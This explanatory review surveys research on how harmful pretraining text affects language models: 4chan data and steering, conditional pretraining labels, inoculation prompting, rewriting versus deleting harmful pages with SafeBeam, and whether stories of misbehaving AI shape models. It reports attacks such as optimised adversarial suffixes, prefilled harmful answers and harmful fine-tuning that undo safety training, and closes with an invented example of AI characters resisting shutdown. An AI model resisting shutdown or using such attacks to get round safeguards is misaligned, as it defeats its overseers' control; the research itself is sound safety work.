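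Another problem is that the models trained with 4chan text saw more text overall. The team compared models after equal numbers of tokens only on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy there ranged from 31.2% to 32.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. They did not repeat the detoxification tests on models trained on equal amounts of text, or add the same quantity of harmless text to see whether it helped as much.

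*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that deleting the toxic 3.39% of sentences from a small training collection made models less biased and slightly less capable. As a control, deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences reduced capability equally but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself contributed to the bias. In the 4chan experiment, an extra tenth of text seems unlikely to explain a 20-point gap under weak steering, but it could account for the small gap after supervised fine-tuning.

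The choice of 4chan may matter more. The dataset comes from a single board, which *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes as having very little moderation and a distinctive slang. When nearly all the added abuse shares one source and vocabulary, it may be unusually easy for a model to separate from other text. Steering could then work partly by moving the model away from that board's style. Abuse on the wider web is scattered through reviews, comments and fiction, and might not produce a direction as useful for steering.

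All the toxicity scores came from Perspective API, whose false positives matter most when toxicity is low. Heavily steered text may also get low toxicity scores because it has become garbled.

The team also tested the models on 200 harmful requests, adding strings of characters optimised to make each model comply. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the model trained without 4chan text and 82% for the model trained with 10%. Strong steering lowered the rates to 46% and 38.5%. The gap between the models under strong steering was 15 requests. If the two sets of results were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. The gap also appeared only at the setting that damaged fluency most, and the loss of coherence may itself stop a model from giving a usable harmful answer.

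### What later experiments add

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on pretraining data as often expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback, which may explain why so few teams attempt them. However, repeating the original experiment at the same size would take fairly little compute, since each training run took less than 12 hours on 16 processors. Several other experiments have tested parts of the claim.

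Coalson and colleagues found mixed evidence when they used ordinary web text to compare filtering with two ways of correcting an unfiltered model. With a 1-billion-parameter model, 36% of prompts led to toxic text after filtering, compared with 43% after DPO on the unfiltered version and 14% when a second model guided the unfiltered version away from toxic tokens as it wrote. The DPO result conflicts with the 4chan experiment, in which the model trained with toxic data scored far lower for toxicity after DPO than the model trained without it did before any correction. The two studies used different training text, preference data and classifiers, any of which could explain the disagreement. Neither study settles whether toxic data makes a model easier to correct, because Coalson and colleagues did not apply DPO to their filtered models.

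They did apply it to models that they had penalised for predicting toxic tokens during pretraining. This lowered toxicity further in three of four models, in one case from 6.5% of prompts to 4.8%, so a model can start with very low toxicity and still respond to correction. The penalised models had toxic text in their training data, though. When the team pushed an ordinary model's activations along its toxicity direction, the model wrote more toxic text. The same push had no effect on a penalised model, but a push the opposite way made its output toxic on every prompt. The penalised model had apparently learned to distinguish toxic text and used this to avoid writing it, which fits the idea that exposure to toxic text is useful.

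In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), Sam, Goyal and colleagues ran the closest test with much more training data. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when the models began to see harmful material that had been rewritten, labelled or turned into refusals. With ordinary text generation, the base model that saw only safe text throughout was the least safe. The other models saw explanations and refusals as well as harmful subjects, so this result doesn't show that unaltered harmful text would have helped.

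Internal measurements from the same experiment bear more directly on the claim. Probes separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models trained on the altered material from the start, especially when it was labelled. Those models also benefited most from a search method that discards continuations the model associates with the harmful label. With ordinary generation, however, models first trained on the material after 20% or 60% of pretraining were often safer. Better internal recognition of harmful text appears to help methods that use it, but does not guarantee safer behaviour in ordinary generation.

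Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, controlled for the amount of training text, which the 4chan experiment did not. They trained copies of a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model on a final 500 million tokens each, using a different kind of text for each copy. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers together with critiques of them. All copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning. Afterwards, these two refused harmful requests about equally often, so the harmful material had not made refusal easier to teach.

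Refusal rates fell less during later training in a copy of the model trained on harmful scenarios with criticism attached than in a copy trained on web text. DPO on UltraFeedback lowered the rate by 24.0 percentage points in the scenario copy and 32.2 points in the web-text copy. Training on arithmetic with rewards for correct answers lowered it by 6.1 and 16.9 points, respectively. Another copy, trained on discussions of how AI systems ought to behave, gained no consistent protection, even though the discussions contained more explicit language of refusal than the scenarios did. Criticized examples of harm therefore seem to have protected refusal in a way that general principles did not.

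The protection had limits. The copy trained on the scenarios also refused more harmless requests, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. When the team trained models on the same scenarios and the same quantity of web text in different orders, refusal fell by about 21 points on average if the scenarios came last and by about 36 points if they came first. The benefit also shrank from 9.1 points to 0.5 when the team added the same 500 million tokens after a model had already trained on 4 trillion. The added text was then only about 0.01% of the total, so this result is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer kept toxic text at 10% throughout training.

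Some effects of pretraining last longer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what models read about AI systems and found that the resulting differences in behaviour persisted through both post-training and further training on harmless data.

It is also unclear whether larger models need extra toxic text to form a usable direction. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter model had formed directions for traits such as "evil" within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and that these early directions could still steer the finished assistant. The 1-billion-parameter models in the 4chan experiment may have needed the extra examples because they were small and were trained on little text. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues did not vary the share of toxic text in the larger model's training data, so they could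 not tell whether more would have made steering gentler or more precise.

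## Can a model learn from labelled harmful text without imitating it?

A model can learn from toxic text and still rarely write any if each passage in its training data is labelled good or bad and the model is then prompted with the good label. Researchers call this conditional pretraining. In small base models, it has reduced toxic output at least as much as filtering, with little loss of other abilities. Its main drawback is that anyone who can supply the bad label can use it to request toxic text.

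### How the labels work

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, developed the version on which several later teams have built. It has four steps:

1. A classifier scores every sentence in the training text for toxicity.
2. Software puts a special token before each sentence. One token stands for "good" and marks sentences that score below a threshold, and another stands for "bad" and marks the rest.
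3. The model trains on all of the text, labels included, by predicting the next token as usual.
4. When the model is in use, software starts it off with the good token and blocks it from producing the bad one.

The difference from ordinary pretraining and from filtering is easiest to see in symbols. Let a document consist of the sentences x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and let p be the probability that the model assigns to a text. Training adjusts the model to make one of these quantities as large as possible, added up over all documents:

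- **Ordinary pretraining:** log p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). The model learns to make every document probable, whatever it contains.
- **Filtering:** log p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) if the average toxicity of the sentences is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The model learns nothing from documents above the threshold.
- **Conditional pretraining:** log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ), where cᵢ is the label of sentence xᵢ. The model learns from every document, but it learns each sentence as something that follows a particular label. It also learns to predict the labels, which gives it practice at anticipating when a text is about to turn toxic.

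In a doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), the first author describes what the good token does with Bayes' rule:

p(x | good) ∝ p(x) × p(good | x)

The chance that the model writes sentence x after the good token is proportional to how common x is in the training text multiplied by how likely x is to be labelled good. As an invented example, suppose 80% of the sentences that follow a certain insult are abusive and 20% are polite, and the classifier labels 1% of the abusive ones and 90% of the polite ones as good. The weights are 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for abuse and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for politeness. After the good token, a perfectly trained model would write abuse about 4% of the time instead of 80%.

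Deleting every bad-labelled sentence that follows the insult would leave exactly the same proportions. In theory, therefore, labels make the output no less toxic than an equally strict deletion would. Their advantage is that the model still learns grammar, facts and vocabulary from the sentences marked bad, so the developer can use a much stricter threshold. A member of the team said in an online discussion that only about the safest 5% of sentences got the good label, which means that most of the sentences marked bad were harmless. Deleting all of them would have removed nearly all the training text.

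Labelling harmful text instead of removing it also keeps the polite sentences that come after abusive ones. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) argues that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn to continue unsafe text safely. A model needs that skill when a user types something abusive, and models trained on filtered data responded badly to such input in earlier experiments.

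### The first experiment

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.3 billion tokens each. They tried the method on three tasks: avoiding toxic language, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing code that follows Python's official style guide. They generated 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and scored them with the tools that had produced the labels.

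Average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model trained with labels, a fall of 92%. Filtering came second for toxicity and personal information, and first for code style. But for personal information and code style, it moved the model's output further from GPT-3's than any other method did. The team used similarity to GPT-3, a much larger model, as a measure of general ability. They repeated the remaining documents to make up for the deleted ones, which may explain some of the damage.

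The team also had another language model, InstructGPT, write sentence openings meant to provoke toxic text from the models. Over ten rounds, it built on the openings that had worked best. The most effective ones, mostly crude insults, drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the labelled one. The attacks were still improving when the test ended, so 0.16 is not an upper limit. The labelled model also leaked less personal information on average, but prompts that listed several email addresses made it leak at a higher rate (0.058 items per character) than any prompt the team lists for the ordinary model (at most 0.036).

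The team also trained a model to make toxic sentences less probable, much as Coalson and colleagues later did with toxic tokens, and this reduced insults more than labelling did. The model scored only 0.008 on its worst prompt. But it did worse on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that the models took after further training. It averaged 68.8, compared with 72.1 for the ordinary model, 71.4 for the labelled one and 71.0 for the filtered one. Repeated runs of the same model varied by about half a point or more, so the gap between the labelled and filtered models is too small to show which method did better. On programming problems, every method reduced ability somewhat, and only filtering caught up with ordinary training when each model had 100 attempts per problem.

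Finally, the team tested whether it was enough to add labels late in training. They took ordinary models that had finished 50% or 90% of their training and used labelled text for the rest. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels in the second half and 0.0023 with labels in the last tenth. The models that got labels late were also more vulnerable to attack. After one round of attacks, one of them leaked as much personal information as the model with labels throughout did after ten.

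This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of starting early. Adding two new tokens to a partly trained model disrupted it for about the first 100 million tokens of further training, which is nearly a third of the training in the last-tenth condition. But developers usually devote much less than a tenth of training to this kind of correction, so late labelling might do even worse in practice.

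The team tested only base models, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels help an assistant refuse harmful requests. They also didn't test whether the labelled model was better than the filtered one at recognising toxic text, the ability that labelling is supposed to preserve.

### Plain-language labels and larger models

Prabhumoye and colleagues did test recognition. They scored each training sample with Perspective API and added readable labels. In one version, the label was a number, "toxicity: 0.5" for toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" for the cleanest. In another, it was a short statement or instruction, such as to complete the text in a toxic or respectable manner, and they left about two thirds of the samples unlabelled. For comparison, they trained models on filtered data, in which clean text replaced the most toxic 4% of samples. The models had 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters.

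When the prompt was preceded by an instruction to write non-toxic text, the models trained with instructions as labels were 61% less likely than ordinary models to write something toxic at least once in 25 attempts. Filtering reduced the likelihood by 17%. Without the instruction, the labels reduced it by only about 7%, so nearly all of their benefit depended on asking for non-toxic text.

The models trained with instructions scored 1.3% higher than ordinary models on four tests of recognising offensive text. The gain is small, but Longpre and colleagues had found that filtering made models worse at this. In Prabhumoye and colleagues' experiment, the filtered models recognised offensive text about as well as ordinary ones, perhaps because the filter had removed so little. A stricter filter might also have narrowed the gap in toxic output between the filtered models and those trained with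 instructions.

Another reason to treat the 61% with caution is that the ordinary and filtered models never received the instruction. An ordinary model may also write more politely if prompted to. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They labelled each document with its web address, so they needed no classifier. Starting the output with Wikipedia's address reduced toxicity even in an ordinary model, though it reduced it more in a model trained with addresses.

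Gao and colleagues also found that labels can improve a model's abilities. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary one on ten standard tests after training on a third less text, and models with up to 8 billion parameters also benefited. They left the web addresses out of the last 10% of training because a model trained with them throughout did worse on prompts without them. The same precaution would probably help with toxicity labels.

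Some developers have used toxicity labels in larger projects. Korbak and colleagues report that Google got good results in PaLM 2, a 2023 model, by labelling only a fraction of its pretraining text. *Safety Pretraining* combines harmfulness tags with other methods.

The most elaborate version, by Castillo and colleagues in November 2026, addresses a weakness of ordinary models. These models have to infer from the prompt what kind of text they are continuing, so whoever writes the prompt can manipulate that inference. A label at the start of the prompt helps, but later text can still outweigh it. The team put labels in a separate part of the model, which influences the text but cannot be altered by it. They also replaced the two labels with 844, each standing for a group of related concepts. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, repeating 54 billion distinct tokens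 about nine times.

To test this control, they steered models towards a concept and let an automated attacker add text to the prompt to stop the models expressing it. The labelled model kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept, while two ordinary models kept 26% and 19%. The ordinary models had trained on far more text and expressed the concept only because the prompt told them to. A smaller experiment gives a fairer comparison, because both models trained on the same data. On a scale from 0 to 2, the labelled model scored between 1.25 and 1.50 after the attacks, while the other scored at most 0.83.

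These concepts were general and did not include toxicity, so the result shows that labels can withstand hostile prompts but not that they would keep harmful text out. Labelling also takes a lot of computing. It took 5–10% of the team's total computing, and would take about half as much as pretraining if the team never repeated any text. The protection works only against people who are limited to writing prompts. When the team changed the model's internal activations directly, its steering weakened about as much as that of ordinary models.

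### Inoculation prompting

A similar idea works in fine-tuning when useful training examples also show some bad behaviour. The developer adds an instruction to the examples to show that behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Two teams tested this independently in 2025 and agreed to call it inoculation prompting. Both of their papers are titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025).

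The clearest demonstration uses harmless data. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on answers to mathematics problems, half in Spanish and half in French. The trained model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. The team repeated the training, adding only the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples, and the resulting model never answered in Spanish. The training answers were the same, but the instruction now explained why some of them were in Spanish.

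The researchers propose that training changes a model only as far as necessary to make the example answers probable. Without the instruction, the model has to become more inclined to speak Spanish in general, but with it, a Spanish answer is already probable and there is little left to learn. This fits their finding that instructions worked only if they described the behaviour. In one test, the team first taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked about as well as naming the language. The effect was weaker in a matching test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capital letters, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

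Wichers and colleagues applied the method to toxic text. They trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen because they were persuasive and abusive. Four of the five instructions they tried, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response", made the model's later replies less abusive than training without an instruction did. This was true even when the model trained without an instruction was asked to be respectful. The replies also became slightly more persuasive. The fifth instruction, which asked for a response that would trigger a moderation system, didn't work.

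Tan and colleagues also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes it misbehave much more widely. Telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" prevented almost all of the wider misbehaviour.

Inoculation takes less work than conditional pretraining, because one instruction can cover a whole dataset and nobody has to judge each example. But the developer must know in advance what the bad behaviour is, and the wording matters a great deal. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues tested, instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before fine-tuning tended to give better protection. This is a problem for models that have already learned to refuse. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that such instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, possibly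 because the model rejected them. A label in pretraining doesn't have this problem, since the model learns what the label means from the text that follows it.

### Does labelling build a switch for bad behaviour?

The main objection to all these methods is that the model can still produce the bad kind of text, and there may even be an easy way to trigger it. In the earlier example, the weights after the bad token are 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 for abuse and 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for politeness, so the model would write abuse about 98% of the time, compared with 80% for an ordinary model.

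Some evidence supports the objection. The team member who described the 5% threshold also said that the models tended to write toxic text after the bad token, though nobody had systematically compared their abilities with the two labels. Tan and colleagues found that other instructions could still bring out traits they had inoculated against. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave on request. But the model trained on abusive Reddit replies was less abusive than the comparison model, even when told to be mean.

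Defenders of labelling can reply that a model needs the same knowledge to recognise harmful text as to write it. To write good text after the good token, a model must have learned p(good | x), the probability that a given sentence x deserves the good label, which also lets it identify sentences that deserve the bad label. Deleting harmful text from the training data weakens both abilities, so a developer who wants a model to recognise abuse has to accept that it could also write some.

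The reply is convincing for abusive language. Most people can write it without help, so an attacker gains little from a switch that makes the model produce it. The reply is weaker for dangerous instructions, because a model can recognise a question about making a poison without knowing the recipe, and training on the recipe teaches the model how to make the poison even if the recipe is labelled as bad. A developer can also use a separate classifier, which doesn't generate text, to recognise harmful content.

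How much the switch matters also depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add the good label to every request and block the bad one. Once it publishes the model's parameters, anyone can undo both. In the discussion of *How to Control an LLM's Behavior*, an online essay in favour of conditional pretraining, one contributor conceded that it would be unwise to publish a model trained with a label for criminality. The contributor suggested training a second model to copy the first with that label permanently off and publishing only the copy, though the copy would be bad at writing crime fiction.

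## Does rewriting harmful text work better than deleting it?

In the main experiment on this question, from *Safety Pretraining*, a model trained on rewritten harmful text gave fewer harmful answers than a model trained with that text deleted. *Safety Pretraining* also reports that deletion did worse than leaving the harmful text unchanged, but the support for that claim is much weaker. In another experiment, where the harmful text consisted of dangerous facts, rewriting did worse than deletion.

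### How the team changed the text

The team worked mainly with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and gave a short reason for each score. Two cheaper models then scored the rest. The Llama models that the team tried as scorers often gave a 4 or 5 to pages that human reviewers had scored 0.

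The score decided what happened to a page:

- Pages scoring 0 stayed as they were.
- Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 in 12 styles, including podcasts and classroom lectures. Its instructions were to give context before any sensitive idea, explain why the idea was sensitive, and make every sentence harmless when read alone. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.
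- Pages scoring 4 or 5 became conversations in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The team varied the speakers' names and occupations to make the conversations more diverse.
- Llama also turned these conversations into articles about the ethics of the request, which the team called moral education.

One of the rewritten pages was a caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It described the positions of the three victims' bodies, mentioned that such postcards were popular souvenirs, and ended with an invitation to post comments. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture. The parent explains that it shows a painful part of the country's history, when racism led some people to do terrible things to others.

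The caption depicted a crime without approving of it. The rewriting added a moral attitude and lost information. The opening of the conversation, which is all the team printed, leaves out the place, the year and the trade in souvenirs.

The team also tagged unsafe text by inserting a special token before about 5% of the words, chosen at random, in each unsafe passage, and never in safe text. Conditional pretraining puts a label before each sentence describing the kind of text that follows, whereas this method teaches the model that the tag may appear anywhere in a harmful passage. Rates of 3% and 10% worked less well.

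### How SafeBeam uses the tags

A model trained with these tags can estimate how likely the tag is to come next, which is a rough measure of how harmful the text has become. SafeBeam uses that estimate while the model writes. It is a version of beam search, a standard method that develops several candidate continuations side by side. Each step works as follows:

1. The software extends every candidate with several of the likeliest next tokens.
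2. For each extended candidate, the model computes the probability that the tag would come next.
3. The software discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the remaining half, it keeps a fixed number of candidates, choosing those that the model rates as most probable overall.

Suppose four candidates have tag probabilities of 0.2%, 1%, 6% and 9%. SafeBeam drops the two at 6% and 9%, even if one of them is the most natural continuation. It then chooses between the other two by ordinary probability.

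SafeBeam has no fixed limit for an acceptable tag probability, so it removes half of the candidates and keeps the other half even when all of them are harmful or all are harmless. It needs more computing than ordinary beam search because the model looks one token ahead for every candidate. Like output screening, it offers no protection if someone runs the model without it.

### What each step contributed

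The team trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and gave them nearly identical post-training, which included examples of refusal. They then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to see whether harmless training would weaken their refusals. The table shows the attack success rate at each stage. The team tested the base models by having them continue harmful passages instead of answering requests, so the first column is only roughly comparable with the others.

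| Model | Base model | After post-training | After benign fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

The models looked almost the same straight after post-training, so tests at that stage would have shown little benefit from rewriting 100 billion tokens. The differences reappeared after training on the mathematics problems, when each model's rate moved most of the way back to its level before post-training. The paper calls the increase for the safety-pretrained models marginal, but without SafeBeam the rate rose from 0.7% to 23.0%. Safety pretraining seems to have lowered the rate the models returned to, without doing much to stop them returning to it.

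The team also added the text changes one at a time. The next table gives the attack success rate after benign fine-tuning and, where the team reported it, the average score on nine standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unaltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
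| Refusals added | 25.1% | not reported |
| Moral education added | 23.0% | 42.9% |

Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with deletion, and by 5.2 points compared with leaving the text alone. Adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5 points, and adding moral education by another 2.1. The first version of the paper gives the final rate as 20.0% in its text and calls moral education the largest gain, but both of its charts show 23.0%. With either figure, moral education had the smallest effect of the three additions. It was added last, when there was less left to improve, so its effect might have been larger in a different order.

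The version of *Safety Pretraining* published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, reports a fall from 38.8% to 8.4%. About half of that fall came from changing the text, and the rest required the tags and SafeBeam. Learning the tags early seems to have mattered, because a model trained with them only in post-training had a rate of about 30% after training on the mathematics problems.

Adding refusals is also a different kind of change from rewriting. Refusals give the model practice at what the test measures, and a developer could add them to any training text, including text that still contains harmful pages. The team did not try that combination, so the fairest comparison between rewriting and deletion is 33.6% against 43.8%.

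Even in that comparison, the rewritten pages may have helped for reasons unrelated to harmful subjects. They contained billions of tokens of tidy, explanatory prose from Llama, which had itself been through safety training, and the model trained on them also had the highest average on the standard tests. A control model trained on harmless pages rewritten in the same styles would have shown how much of the gain came from the style alone.

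### Does deletion make a model more dangerous?

The model trained only on pages scoring 0 had an attack success rate 5 points higher than the model trained on everything. The team's explanation is that a model that has never seen unsafe text cannot learn how to respond to it. This fits the 4chan experiment, in which some exposure to abuse made later correction more effective. However, the safe-only model did see harmful requests, along with suitable refusals, in post-training before the test. If the team is right, those examples must have come too late or been too few.

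A gap of 5 points is also small for a comparison within one family of small models. The chart gives a single figure for each kind of training text and no margin of error. *Deep Ignorance* rightly describes the filtered models in this experiment and a related one as only "sometimes" less robust to certain attacks.

Deletion also removed many pages that merely discussed a painful subject, because the team had designed its scoring to catch as much unsafe material as possible and kept only pages that scored 0. The remaining text must have been less varied. The model's average on the standard tests hardly changed, which suggests that it was not weaker in general, but those tests mainly cover science, common sense and arithmetic. They would not show whether the model had read fewer arguments, confessions or crime reports, any of which might help it understand a harmful request. Deleting an equally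 large and varied set of harmless pages would have been a useful control, as it was in the BabyLM experiment on bias.

The comparison also didn't include a model trained on text with only the worst pages removed, those scoring 4 or 5, although developers are most likely to use this kind of filter. Deleting those pages and keeping the milder ones might have been safer than either extreme. Many developers still rely on selective deletion. For Beam, released in November 2026, Reflection AI used automated filters to remove or redact sexual content and sensitive personal information, and it plans to add detection of individual harms later.

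Sam and colleagues provide more evidence that deleting harmful text works less well than rewriting it. Their base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. None of their models trained on the original harmful pages, so they couldn't test whether deletion is also worse than leaving those pages unchanged. All five researchers had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, and they reused its altered texts and model design.

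### When to introduce the altered text

That later experiment tested when it is best to introduce the altered texts. The team added the rewritten pages, refusals and tags at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never (which the team called 100%). Until then, each model trained only on safe text. The table shows which starting point gave the best result on each test.

| Test | Best start |
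|---|---|
| Ordinary generation, base model | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary generation, after post-training | 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary generation, after benign fine-tuning | about 20% |
| SafeBeam, at all three stages | 0% |
| Adversarial suffixes, ordinary generation | no clear difference |
| Adversarial suffixes, SafeBeam | 20% or 60% |
| Internal separation of safe and harmful text | 0% |

To create the adversarial suffixes, the team spent 500 steps optimising a string of characters at the end of each request, aiming to make the model's answer begin with "Sure". They measured internal separation with probes on each model's final layer. Starting early helped mainly when the text was tagged.

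SafeBeam works best with an early start, plausibly because it relies on the model's estimate of the tag's probability and an early start gives the model more practice at estimating it. But if so, an early start should also help SafeBeam resist adversarial suffixes, and a delayed start did much better there. For ordinary generation, Sam and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that a model's safe behavior may last longer if it learns general language first.

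Models that started later also trained on less altered text. The model that started 60% of the way through training had rewritten pages and refusals only in the last 40%. The researchers point out that more altered text did not consistently make models safer, so quantity cannot explain the whole pattern, but it could explain part of it. A cleaner test would give every model the same amount of altered text and vary only when it appears in training.

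The error ranges for ordinary generation come from sampling answers five times, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the pretraining, which took 32 high-end processors about a week per run. The choice between 20% and 60% is therefore less certain than the finding that some altered text worked better than none.

In theory, the main advantage of rewriting over deletion is that it preserves knowledge, which the experiment also tested. The model trained with altered text from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. In *Safety Pretraining*, however, adding the rewritten pages lowered the score on the same questions from 34.6% to 33.0%. The results conflict on whether rewriting helps a model retain facts, although average ability changed little in both experiments.

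Altered text did not make the models much more reluctant to answer harmless questions. With ordinary generation, models that started at 0% or 20% were slightly more willing to comply than those that started later. With SafeBeam, an early start led to slightly more refusals, but the answers the models gave were more often helpful. In some of the refusals, the model produced the tag itself, which ended the answer. A developer could replace such an answer with a standard apology.

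### When rewriting preserves the danger

Rewriting a harmful page aims to keep its information while changing the attitude it expresses. This is useful when the attitude is the problem, as in a racist account of a real event, but not when the information itself is dangerous, because adding a warning to a poison recipe leaves the recipe intact.

Li and colleagues tested both rewriting and deletion in their artificial world of drugs. The rewritten sentences described the injury as dangerous but still named the drug that would cause it. When an attacker supplied the opening words of an answer, attacks succeeded 43.0% of the time after rewriting and 30.6% after deletion. After benign fine-tuning, the rates were 62.0% for rewriting and 43.2% for deletion.

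This is the reverse of the ranking in *Safety Pretraining*, but the two results are compatible. In the artificial world, every harmful sentence stated a dangerous fact, and the rewriting used simple templates that preserved it. *Safety Pretraining* used web pages that contained many kinds of harm, and it turned the worst pages into refusals instead of rewriting them. The model trained on the artificial world was also less than a tenth of the size. This suggests that a developer should choose between rewriting and deleting a page according to whether the harm lies in its attitude or its information, a difference that a single score from 0 to 5 doesn't record.

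Li and colleagues also tested SafeLM, the model released with *Safety Pretraining*. They fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, a much harsher test than fine-tuning on mathematics problems. SafeLM's attack success rate rose above 75%, as did an ordinary model's. With SafeBeam, SafeLM's rate was still above 60%. Safety pretraining therefore gave little protection against deliberate attempts to undo it.

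SafeLM also turned out to be less helpful than the original experiment had suggested. In that experiment, safety pretraining had not increased refusals of 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. On 300 everyday requests, Li and colleagues rated 88.7% of SafeLM's answers as helpful, compared with 93.7% for their own ordinary model. On a test of following precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13.1% and the ordinary model 27.4%. Li and colleagues blame excessive refusal, but differences in the models' post-training could also explain much of the gap. SafeLM did better on general knowledge, probably because it had trained on six times as much text.

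Li and colleagues mainly criticize the position of the tags. The software places them at random, so a tag can appear before the harmful words it is supposed to mark. The model learns that something nearby is unsafe, but it doesn't learn to judge what it has just written, and the tags are much less effective without SafeBeam. Li and colleagues instead inserted a short verdict after every passage of up to about 100 words. The verdict marked the passage as safe or named the type of harm, and the text stopped after any unsafe verdict. They kept using the verdicts in post-training so that the finished model would check its answers as it wrote them.

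One experiment in the artificial world combined verdicts with deletion of the harmful sentences. Attacks succeeded 7.6% of the time when the attacker supplied the opening words and 2.2% of the time after benign fine-tuning. The model answered 75.0% of harmless questions correctly, about the same as with deletion alone. Teaching the model to judge its output worked better here than deleting or rewriting its training text.

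They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of web text and tested them by supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. The model trained without verdicts then gave an unsafe answer 64.2% of the time. Adding verdicts only in pretraining did not help (65.5%), while adding them only in post-training lowered the rate to 17.7%. Using them in both stages lowered it to 7.5%. Most of the benefit came from post-training, and the pretraining verdicts helped only when post-training also used them. The *Safety Pretraining* team had taken a similar precaution by including some tagged examples in post-training.

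These protections also depend on the developer keeping control of the model. In the fine-tuning tests, Li and colleagues added a few examples from the model's earlier post-training to the new training data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without those two measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.8% after harmless fine-tuning, and from 7.0% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

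## Do descriptions of misbehaving AI make AI systems misbehave?

Descriptions of misbehaving AI can make small models misbehave, at least on multiple-choice questions about how an AI should act. In the main experiment, deleting most text about AI before pretraining lowered the share of harmful choices from 45% to 31%. Adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it much further, to 9%. But when OpenAI gave some of the same documents to a larger model, the documents did not consistently change its behaviour in realistic conversations and tasks.

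Descriptions of misbehaving AI include science fiction about murderous computers, news reports of chatbots that deceived their users, and research papers warning that future systems may resist shutdown. Most of this text isn't toxic, so a toxicity filter would keep it.

### From reading about AI to acting as one

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, argued that a model trained to predict essays about powerful AI having bad goals may become more likely to adopt such goals. The same essays might also teach a model how to get around security and monitoring, but that knowledge would not itself be a harmful disposition.

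Developers often begin an assistant's instructions with words such as "You are an AI assistant". For a model that predicts text, those words work much like the labels in conditional pretraining, except that their meaning comes from whatever descriptions of AI are in the training text, rather than from anyone's deliberate choice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training text contains 100 scenes in which an AI learns that its owners plan to shut it down, and that the AI resists in 80 of them. A model that had learned this pattern and nothing else relevant would make an AI character resist 80% of the time. A developer could change that in several ways:

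- Deleting 60 of the 80 scenes of resistance leaves 20 scenes of each kind, so the rate falls to 50%.
- Adding 220 scenes in which the AI accepts the shutdown leaves 80 scenes of resistance out of 320, or 25%.
- Doing both leaves 20 out of 260, or about 8%.

Deletion could in principle bring the rate to zero, but only if the filter caught every scene of resistance and spared the others.

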